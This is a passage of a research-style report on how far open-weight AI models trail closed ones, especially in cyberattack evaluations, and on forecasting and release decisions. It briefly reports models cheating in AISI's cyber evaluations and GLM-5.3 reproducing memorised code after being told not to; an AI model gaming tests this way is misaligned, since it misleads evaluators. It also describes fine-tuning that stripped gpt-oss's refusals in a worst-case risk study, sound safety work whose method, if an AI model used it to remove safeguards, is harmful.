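The lag equals the doubling time, so GLM-5's horizon would have been half that of the best closed models. Their horizon was about three hours, so GLM-5's would have been about an hour and a half.

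The results also depended heavily on how many tokens a model could use. Raising the limit from two million to ten million increased GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the study's doubling rate, an increase that large would otherwise take about ten months. Giving a cheap open-weight model a much higher token limit might therefore make up for some or all of its lag, but only if open-weight models gain as much from extra tokens as GPT-5.3-Codex did. GLM-5.2's stall at step 11 is a reason to doubt that they do.

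### The jump of April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, so they could fix their software first. AISI published its first results for GPT-5.5 on 30 April. Before April 2025, no model had completed any of AISI's expert-level tasks. A year later, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4% of them and Mythos Preview on 68.6%.

Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones. It did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, according to appsecadventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of AISI's results. GPT-5.5 completed the network in two of ten attempts.

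Epoch AI measured the size of the jump with a cyber version of the ECI, which combines about fifteen benchmarks, including AISI's tasks and networks. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. An open-weight developer that kept pace with the old trend would therefore need about seven months longer than usual to match Mythos Preview.

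The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, which are working attacks on known flaws. The difference between the two closed models was easy to miss at first because some early tests used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, and several older benchmarks were too easy to show a gap.

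Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding new flaws. Organisations that used it reported many more flaws than before, but they also spent far more on the search. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The start-up AISLE claims even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. If so, open-weight models may trail by much less in finding flaws than in exploiting them. However, recognising a flaw that someone has already located is easier than finding it in a large program.

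### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested it together before the weights came out. According to the UK AISI / CAISI (2026) assessment, it was better than GLM-5.2 but well below the best closed models:

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
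| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Well above Kimi K3 |
| Flaws for which the model gained full control, out of 41 | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |

Full control, the most serious outcome the benchmark records, means that the model could run any program on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved it. Its ExploitBench score was also lower than the 40.7% that GPT-5.5 achieved in CAISI's earlier test. The two tests are only roughly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in the earlier one and 24% in the later one, but a difference of that size would not close the gap between Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5.

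On the network, Kimi K3 came closer to the April level. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and AISI and CAISI take this as evidence that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it has initial access. Four publicly released closed models had already completed the attack, and the best two did so in six and seven of ten attempts.

Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate of under 1% to about 45%. Its result is therefore not reliably different from Mythos Preview's first result of three in ten. Even a low rate matters, because an attacker needs only one success. If attempts were independent and each had a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

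The average number of steps may also make Kimi K3 look closer to the leaders than it was. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that the later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, after a two-week delay for more safety testing, and at first gave access only to selected security partners. Z.ai reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test based on known software flaws, above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, it ranked third among the models Z.ai tested, behind those two, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

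The CyberGym result is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 had caught up. Epoch AI had already concluded in June that the leading models were close to the highest score CyberGym allows, partly because some of its task descriptions are too vague.

Outside tests disagree about how close GLM-5.3 came to the closed models. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* collects three of them:

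- Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos.
- Irregular found that it completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate assessment with different tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten.
- The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), of which CAISI is part, called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading US systems.

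Epoch AI estimates a longer lag. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, October 2026) ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on the cyber index, at a level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

On this evidence, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos in one test of exploit development, but no broad test shows that it matched the closed models of April. Anthropic's result deserves some caution because the company competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting access to models with strong cyber skills.

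A model well behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Later in October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six releases of Firefox, using flaws whose fixes had not yet reached users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

Closed models had meanwhile improved. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder simulated network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted attack route. The two Astra models took control of it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The typical successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were responding, and a faulty network setting made the start easier than AISI had intended. AISI reported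 no open-weight results for this network, so the lag at this level of difficulty is unknown.

### Why the estimates differ

| Source | Open-weight model | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research | GLM-5 | 291 timed tasks | 5.7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4.3 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Four cyber benchmarks | About 4 months |
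| NIST | GLM-5.3 | Cyber tasks | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

The length of the tasks may explain why AISI's two figures for GLM-5.2 differ. The model did about as well as Opus 4.6 on short tasks, but on the network it may have lost track of a long plan or lacked a skill that the attack required. The four-month figure is more relevant to a security team that worries about attackers who use AI as an assistant. If the team's main concern is AI that carries out whole attacks alone, the seven-month figure is more relevant, though less certain.

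The April jump probably explains much of the disagreement about GLM-5.3. Few closed models fall between the level of February 2026, set by Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and the much higher level of April, so an open-weight model that lands between them has two possible lags. For example, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, just above Opus 4.6's 16 and below Mythos Preview's 22. Its lag is more than five months counting from the last closed model it matched, but less than four counting from the first closed model that was better.

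A lag of four months puts a model launched in August level with the closed models of April, and a lag of six to seven months puts it level with those of January and February. NIST and Epoch AI may therefore agree about how good GLM-5.3 is and differ mainly in how they count the lag. They also used different tests, and Epoch AI's index gives a lot of weight to exploit development, where Mythos Preview improved most.

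Epoch AI's estimated lag of six to seven months in cyber is longer than its general estimate of four months largely because the general figure counts near ties as level. Under the stricter rule, the general lag was six months, almost the same as in cyber.

Some scores may also be too high because models broke the rules of the tests. In July AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to. If open-weight models cheat more often than closed ones, their true lag is longer than the scores suggest, but no published comparison establishes whether they do.

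These estimates all compare release dates, which can differ from the dates when attackers can first use a capability. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open-weight release, separates the lag between releases from the time a given group needs to find a good enough substitute and from the date of an actual attack or defence. A group that can get round a closed model's safeguards does not have to wait for an open-weight model, while a group without suitable hardware may have to wait longer. In the paper's example from defence, Hugging Face reported that commercial models refused to analyse material from a live attack, so it used its own copy of GLM-5.2.

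### Is there a measurement for biology?

No comparable estimate of the lag in biology appears to exist. Epoch AI's published work on open-weight models looks at general ability, cyber and visual reasoning but has no estimate for biology, and AISI had not published one by late November 2026.

Two AISI studies from October 2026 come closest to the subject. In one, AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models made them safer, but that further training might undo this. In the other, AISI tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information, an ability that would weaken any attempt to control access to the originals. Neither compares when closed and open-weight models reached the same level.

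CAISI included biology in its assessment of GLM-5.2 only to test the model's safeguards. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models. CAISI scored whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct. A model that gave detailed but wrong answers could get a high score, so the test does not measure GLM-5.2's capability in biology.

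General science tests are not a good substitute for a dedicated biology test. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond, but that test consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and does not measure whether a model can help someone carry out laboratory work. Cyber is easier to test because a computer can check whether an attack on a simulated network succeeded. A biology test of similar quality would need expert judges or laboratory experiments, and researchers would have to repeat it on several generations of open-weight and closed models to calculate a lag.

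## What sets the length of the lag, and how to forecast it

The lag ends when another developer can build a model as good as the closed one and a developer with that ability publishes the weights. Computing power and technical knowledge mostly determine when others can build it, while publication is largely a commercial choice. Cottier found that for about eleven of the 23 months between GPT-3 and OPT-175B, other companies could build such a model but would not share it widely. In April 2026, the lag was eight months but could have been two if Meta had not kept one model closed.

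### A simple model of catching up

Some simple arithmetic, which is an illustration and not a published forecast, shows how long a developer with less compute needs to catch up. Suppose a leader trains a model with an amount of compute C, and a follower has only C/r. The follower's compute grows b-fold each year, while better methods and data reduce the compute needed for the same ability g-fold each year. After t years:

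follower's compute = C × b^t / r

compute needed = C / g^t

The follower catches up when the two amounts are equal, which happens when (g × b)^t = r. Solving for t gives:

lag = ln r / (ln g + ln b)

If the follower starts with a tenth of the leader's compute (r = 10), and g = 3 and b = 4, the lag is 2.30 / (1.10 + 1.39) = 0.93 years, or about 11 months.

The value of b comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which cites an estimate that the compute behind notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. For r, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Single training runs give a similar ratio. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, though it labels this figure speculative. That is 11 times its estimate for Kimi K2.5 and 16 times that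 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

The lag grows much more slowly than the difference in compute. With the same g and b, a follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute would be 22 months behind, only twice as far behind as a follower with a tenth.

### How fast training gets cheaper

The least certain number in the formula is g, the rate of what researchers call algorithmic progress. The name is somewhat misleading because much of the gain may come from better training data. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on government control of advanced AI, reports published estimates of g ranging from 3 to 60.

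Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a central estimate of 6. They first placed models on a common scale of ability, using the method behind the ECI. They then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family, the models differ in size but share the same training methods, so the comparison shows how much ability extra compute buys. On average, ability rose by 0.168 units each time the natural logarithm of compute rose by one. Better methods and data added 0.297 units a year at the frontier without any extra compute, so:

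g = exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate depends heavily on those three families. The LLaMA 2 models alone give a value of 4, and the LLaMA 3.1 models give 20. Ho and colleagues distrusted the higher figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, those trained on another model's outputs. A follower can use distillation and knows from the leader's success that the goal is achievable, so it may progress faster than their estimate implies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tries to measure this faster rate. For each of a series of scores on the Intelligence Index, it tracks the least compute any model had needed to reach that score. The compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold.

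Those results are fragile because the rates for single scores ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one reader objected that developers tune newer models more closely to benchmarks. Reasoning models also shift some of the compute from training to use, which a count of training compute misses. Yet the same reader thought 3-fold a year was too low, and forecast that the compute needed to reach one high score would fall roughly 13-fold over the next year.

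Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates and offers a personal best guess of 10 from its author. The table shows the lag for each estimate, again with r = 10 and b = 4:

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Older study of pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 11 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) | 9 months (5 to 20) |
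| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold (80% interval 2 to 50) | 7.5 months (5 to 13) |
| MIRI, overall expectation | 20-fold (80% interval 2 to 200) | 6 months (4 to 13) |
| MIRI, weighted average | About 60-fold | 5 months |

*The Price of Progress* (2025) also finds a threefold yearly gain, but it uses the prices of running open models. Since g concerns training, this figure is not another estimate of g.

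We can also use the formula to estimate g from the lag. For a lag of six months, the best estimate for general ability in mid-2026, g × b must equal 10^2, or 100. If b is 4, g is 25, which is higher than most estimates. The lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks would require a g of only 4 to 8, close to the central estimate of Ho and colleagues. Either followers cut their compute needs unusually fast or public tests overstate their ability, and the formula can't show which.

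### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats progress as a gradual fall in cost, but some of it comes in jumps. When OpenAI introduced reasoning models, other developers first had to work out how to train one. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

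It also assumes that better methods help large and small developers equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found otherwise when it compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. To get the same result, the transformer needed about a sixth of the compute at 10^15 FLOP and a twenty-sixth at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If new methods continue to help more at larger scales, a developer with a tenth of the compute gains less from each of them, and the true lag is longer than the formula gives. However, the experiments were far smaller than any commercial training run.

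The assumed fourfold growth in compute may also be too high for recent open-weight models. DeepSeek trained R1-0528, its May 2025 model, with 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. Kimi K2.5, released eight months later, took 5.8 × 10^24, which implies growth of only about 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, with g = 3, the lag would be 17 months. These figures cover only single training runs, and companies spend most of their compute on experiments.

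### Why cheaper training does not close the gap

Followers often don't catch up with the leaders, even though training gets cheaper every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) explains why by distinguishing two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. For example, training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But every developer, including the leaders, also gets a better model for the same money, which the paper calls the performance effect.

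Suppose training becomes twice as efficient. A company with $10 million can now train a model that would have cost $20 million, and a company with $100 million can train one that would have cost $200 million. The smaller company gains abilities that the larger one already had, but the larger one gains new abilities too and still has ten times as much effective compute.

The leader's advantage is greatest when a small increase in compute produces a new kind of ability, because other developers lack it for a while. The advantage is smallest near a performance ceiling, where further improvement has little practical value. For example, programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so a better-funded developer had almost nothing left to gain. Followers catch up completely on such tasks, and they may do so for one use of AI long before they do for others.

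In their basic model, Pilz and colleagues hold each developer's spending constant. They acknowledge that large companies have increased their spending faster than others and may keep their best methods secret, both of which widen the gap. They also assume at first that developers can use only the models they train themselves. When a company publishes a model's weights, others can use it too, so the lag can fall to zero without any of them training an equally good model, as happened with Whisper.

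### How developers with less compute keep up

*Keeping up with the GPTs* examines three ways a developer could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Each helps the developer catch up only if the leader benefits less from it.

A follower can invent better methods of its own, as DeepSeek has, but Epoch AI sees no reason to expect poorer companies to invent faster than richer ones. A shortage of compute gives developers a reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it, but testing ideas also takes compute, and richer companies can pay for more talent. Epoch AI puts the pay of junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic at about twice that of their counterparts at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. Modern language models and reasoning models both came from companies with plenty of compute.

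Copying a result is easier than achieving it first. After Google DeepMind showed in late 2020 that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, within about seven months and with little information about the original. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on one measure, against AlphaFold 2's 90%. Followers also learn from published papers and from researchers who change jobs. However, leaders can copy followers too, and can do so easily when followers publish their weights and methods. Epoch AI doubts that copying alone could offset a tenfold difference in compute.

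The remaining method, distillation, favours the follower more clearly. In the original technique, a small model learns from the probabilities that a larger one assigns to every possible next word. Outsiders rarely get these from a closed model, so they collect its written answers instead and train on those. The method can transfer some skills very cheaply. DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples from R1, some 4 billion tokens in all:

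| Model | Weights used per token | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest model kept most of R1's score on the mathematics test, but less than half of it on the science questions. So a distilled model can look much closer to its source on one benchmark than on another.

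Epoch AI guesses from this and other patchy evidence that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold. In the formula, a threefold saving on top of ordinary progress would lower r from 10 to 3.3 and the lag from 11 months to about 6. MIRI's values of g already reflect distillation, so making this adjustment with them would count it twice. Distillation cannot replace all of a developer's own training, because reasoning models also improve by trial and error, which requires suitable practice tasks and a lot of compute.

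### The dispute over distillation

American companies say that Chinese developers have distilled their models on a large scale and against their terms of use. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI in February 2026 of creating more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and using them for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The same month, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work.

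The US government went further that September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and has significantly shortened their development times. Later that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

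China's Ministry of Commerce called the US government's allegations groundless, and its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. When US officials made similar claims about Kimi K3 in July, several researchers pointed to the lack of evidence, and some credited Moonshot's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). American companies may also borrow from Chinese models. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) repeats a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data.

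There is much stronger evidence that distillation takes place than for any claim about how much it matters. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax alone could have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. That is 25 times as much as DeepSeek used to train its small models on R1's outputs. It would be enough to improve a model noticeably, but the amount of data is not enough to work out how many months a company saved. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the other model's outputs, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison for a leading Chinese model.

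The accusers' figures also come mostly from their own account records, which outsiders cannot inspect. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* describes later claims about models from October 2026, which rest largely on anonymous sources. Similar answers from two models are also weak evidence of copying, because both models may have learned from the same web pages.

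New safeguards may provide a better test of distillation's effect on the lag. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its latest measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If distillation is the main reason for the short lag, open-weight models should take longer to match future Claude models than the 4.8 months they took to match Claude Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis's tests. The test would be imperfect because followers could distill another company's model instead.

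### Why companies open and close their models

A developer that can match the frontier may still keep its model closed. Meta was the best-known supporter of open release. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that openness protects users' privacy, makes models safer through outside scrutiny and lets other developers improve them. By April 2026 Meta had changed course and released Muse Spark only as a hosted model. Epoch AI noted that Meta reportedly still planned to release open versions of its new models eventually.

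Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 with an ECI score of 155.11. The first closed models to score higher, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, had come out on 5 February. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, the lag on 8 April would have been 62 days. Instead, the best model with published weights was Kimi K2.5, so the lag was 244 days.

Keeping a company's models closed lengthens the lag only if they are clearly better than what others publish. Alibaba publishes most of its models but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024, which has sometimes made no difference. Its hosted Qwen 3.6 Plus, from around the same time as Muse Spark, scored 149.08, slightly more than the open Kimi K2.5's 148.22. GPT-5 was the first closed model to pass either score, so publishing the Qwen weights would not have shortened the lag.

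Companies also move towards openness. Baidu had been committed to closed models but published the weights of ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek's success with R1 as one of its reasons.

Commercial interests explain much of this, though companies' own statements are an unreliable guide to their motives. A company with the best model can charge high prices for access, and publishing the weights would let other hosts undercut it. A company that is behind has less to lose by publishing and may gain users and attention. Open weights probably also help Chinese companies, because foreign customers who would not send data to a server in China can run the model elsewhere. Epoch AI says some Chinese developers may be competing on price instead of ability.

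Open release is easier to justify while a company is behind. If Moonshot or Z.ai caught up with the leaders, it would have the same reason to close its models as Meta and Alibaba. Rising training costs would add to the pressure to close, since a developer earns nothing directly when another company hosts its published model. Cloutier and colleagues report that one such host, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March 2026.

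### Will the lag shrink or grow?

SemiAnalysis found that catch-up times had halved with each new kind of model, which supports forecasting a shorter lag. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leading company makes a breakthrough and others then work out how to copy it. They expect no method to stay secret forever. But in such a cycle the lag can jump when the next breakthrough arrives, so a short lag late in one cycle is a poor guide to the lag at the start of the next.

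A more theoretical argument is that extra compute brings ever smaller improvements. MIT IDE (2026), a research group on the digital economy, therefore expects models with modest training budgets to approach the best ones. If it is right, the capability gap should shrink even while leaders keep spending far more. The gap had not shrunk by May 2026, when it was still about 8 points on the ECI.

The main argument for a longer lag is that the difference in compute between American and Chinese developers may grow. American companies are building data centres with millions of chips, while export controls and weaker domestic chips hold back Chinese developers. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Chinese companies can still rent computing abroad or buy smuggled chips, and China's own chips may eventually catch up. Epoch AI thinks the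 gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, and is less sure about the longer term.

Leaders could also pull ahead by using their best models to speed up their own research, or by keeping those models from the public, which would prevent followers from using their outputs for distillation. Finally, the most valuable new methods may take a lot of compute to develop. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* suggests that some advances show their full value only in large training runs, which poorer developers cannot afford.

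The formula helps to judge how much these changes would matter. With g × b set to 100, so that a tenfold difference in compute gives the six-month lag seen in mid-2026, other cases follow:

| Change | Lag |
|---|---|
| None | 6 months |
| Leader has 20 times the follower's compute | 7.8 months |
| Leader has 100 times the follower's compute | 12 months |
| Follower's compute grows twofold a year, not fourfold | 7.1 months |
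| Distillation stops, and had been saving a threefold amount of compute | 8.9 months |

The last row assumes that distillation is a one-off saving, so that losing it is like having a third of the compute. None of these changes alone would bring back a two-year lag, but a halt to publication could, however capable the unpublished models became. A forecaster should therefore start from the most recent measured lag and adjust it by a month or two for changes in compute. The larger uncertainty is whether the few companies near the frontier that still publish their best models, chiefly Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, will keep doing so.

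## Using the lag to decide whether to release a model

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, so it has to judge beforehand how much the release would add to what people can already do. The usual argument for release is that comparable models are already public. That argument holds only if those models are comparable in the abilities that could cause harm, and if the developer has tested its own model after modifying it as an attacker would. The developer also needs a fixed limit, because small increases from successive releases can add up to a large one.

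### The argument from marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. The argument runs as follows:

1. Open-weight models with comparable abilities already exist.
2. Anyone who wants to misuse those abilities can use the existing models, so this release adds little risk.
3. A release that adds little risk may go ahead.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and their co-authors set out a way to check such claims in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. For each kind of misuse, the developer should:

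1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how serious it already is without open models.
3. Establish what defences exist, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Gather evidence of how much risk open models add.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They point out that an incomplete study may still be right, but it does not by itself show that open models increase the risk. It doesn't show that the risk is low either.

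They also worked through two examples. They judged the marginal risk low in the case of attackers looking for software flaws, because these attackers already had automated tools in 2024, defenders could use the same tools, and the researchers knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open model. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, people with no technical skill could then use the result, and many of these models ran on a phone.

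The cyber example relied on the assumptions that defenders would keep their better access to such tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. That analysis needs repeating now that models are much stronger. In August 2026 Axios reported that researchers at the company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

Kapoor and colleagues' framework cannot weigh benefits against risks or account for what is lost by withholding a model, so they do not offer it as a complete method for deciding on a release. This weakens the last step of the argument, because if equally good models are already public, a new one adds little benefit as well as little risk. A developer can reply that its model is cheaper to run or easier to adapt, but those features also help people who want to misuse it.

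### Which abilities to compare

Two models can be close in one skill and far apart in a related one. The page for Z.ai's model on Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3*, compares it with Kimi K3, an earlier open-weight model, and with Anthropic's closed Fable 5:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, finding software flaws | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench, turning flaws into attacks | 54.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% |
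| ExploitGym, attacks developed in 2 hours | 105 | 36 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, attacks developed in 6 hours | 130 | 70 | 247 |

How much GLM-5.3 appeared to add to what was already public depended on which benchmark Z.ai looked at. It added less than 5 points on CyberGym but 22 on ExploitBench, and on ExploitGym it developed almost three times as many attacks in two hours as Kimi K3. According to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, these are the company's own figures, and nobody had independently verified them when it announced the model.

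Test scores also don't measure how many people can run a model. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) puts the minimum for running Z.ai's model at 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model needs only 16. A small model that only matches a large one can still add risk, because many more people can run it.

### Whether a closed model counts as available

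*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) notes that a developer can measure marginal risk against closed models or against older technologies. The choice of baseline can reverse the result. Publishing the weights of Meta's Muse Spark in April 2026 would have added nothing new compared with closed models, but Muse Spark scored about 7 points higher on the ECI than the best open-weight model.

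The case for counting closed models is that their safeguards often fail. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a hosted model is safe, because people get around its restrictions. An attacker can also split a harmful task into questions that look harmless on their own.

Even so, a hosted model is less useful to an attacker than a copy of the weights, because the developer can still step in, and a long attack gives it more chances to do so. Some closed models are also not sold to the public. Anthropic, for example, offers Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 without its cyber safeguards, only to organisations it has vetted. A developer that compares its model with a closed rival should therefore count the rival only to the extent that attackers can get the harmful ability out of it in practice, and should test whether they can.

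### When small steps add up

Suppose every developer publishes a model only if it scores no more than 4 points above the best open-weight model on the ECI. Four releases after DeepSeek's R1-0528 would all have passed:

| Open-weight model | ECI score | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, May 2025 | 142.19 | |
| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 | 145.81 | 3.62 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | 146.46 | 0.65 |
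| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 148.22 | 1.76 |
| Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 151.60 | 3.38 |

Together they raised the level of open-weight models by 9.4 points in less than a year, more than the gap of about 8 points between open-weight and closed models in early 2026. The ECI measures general ability, but the same arithmetic applies to a dangerous skill. OpenAI used similar reasoning in 2019 when it justified publishing the full GPT-2 partly by its small advantage over the previous version.

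One reply is that a developer can only decide about its own model, and withholding it does not undo the release of others that are almost as good. This is true of the earlier releases, but a developer at the front of the open-weight group would still be making a more capable model openly available than any before it.

A better reply is that small steps give defenders time to adapt. Kapoor and colleagues include this in their framework because the added risk depends on how defences respond. But this argument holds only if defences improve at least as fast as the models, and a developer would have to show that for each kind of misuse.

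A fixed limit prevents the steps from adding up unnoticed. The developer decides in advance what level of dangerous ability it will not publish, whatever its rivals have done. But if a rival publishes a model above that limit, keeping to the limit means the developer gives up the benefits of release and prevents little harm, unless its restraint influences others. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can reveal such coordination problems but cannot solve them.

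### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI used both a fixed limit and a comparison with other open-weight models before it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI first confirmed that the larger model in its normal form stayed below the "High" level of its safety policy. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful new help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI then asked whether attackers could raise the model to High by fine-tuning it, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

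Developers often report how frequently a model refuses dangerous requests, but this is a poor measure of what an attacker could do with the weights. On one set of questions about biological threats, gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as the company could make it.

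They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least $1 million, who could train such a model much further but not build one from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without reducing its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and gave it specialised material, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 security puzzles.

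They compared the fine-tuned model with three open-weight models (DeepSeek-R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had already placed o3 below High. The biology results were:

| Test | Compared with open-weight models | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | About equal to Kimi K2 | 1 point better |
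| Finding errors in published protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Worse |
| Long questions about biological threats | No clear difference from any of the three | Worse |
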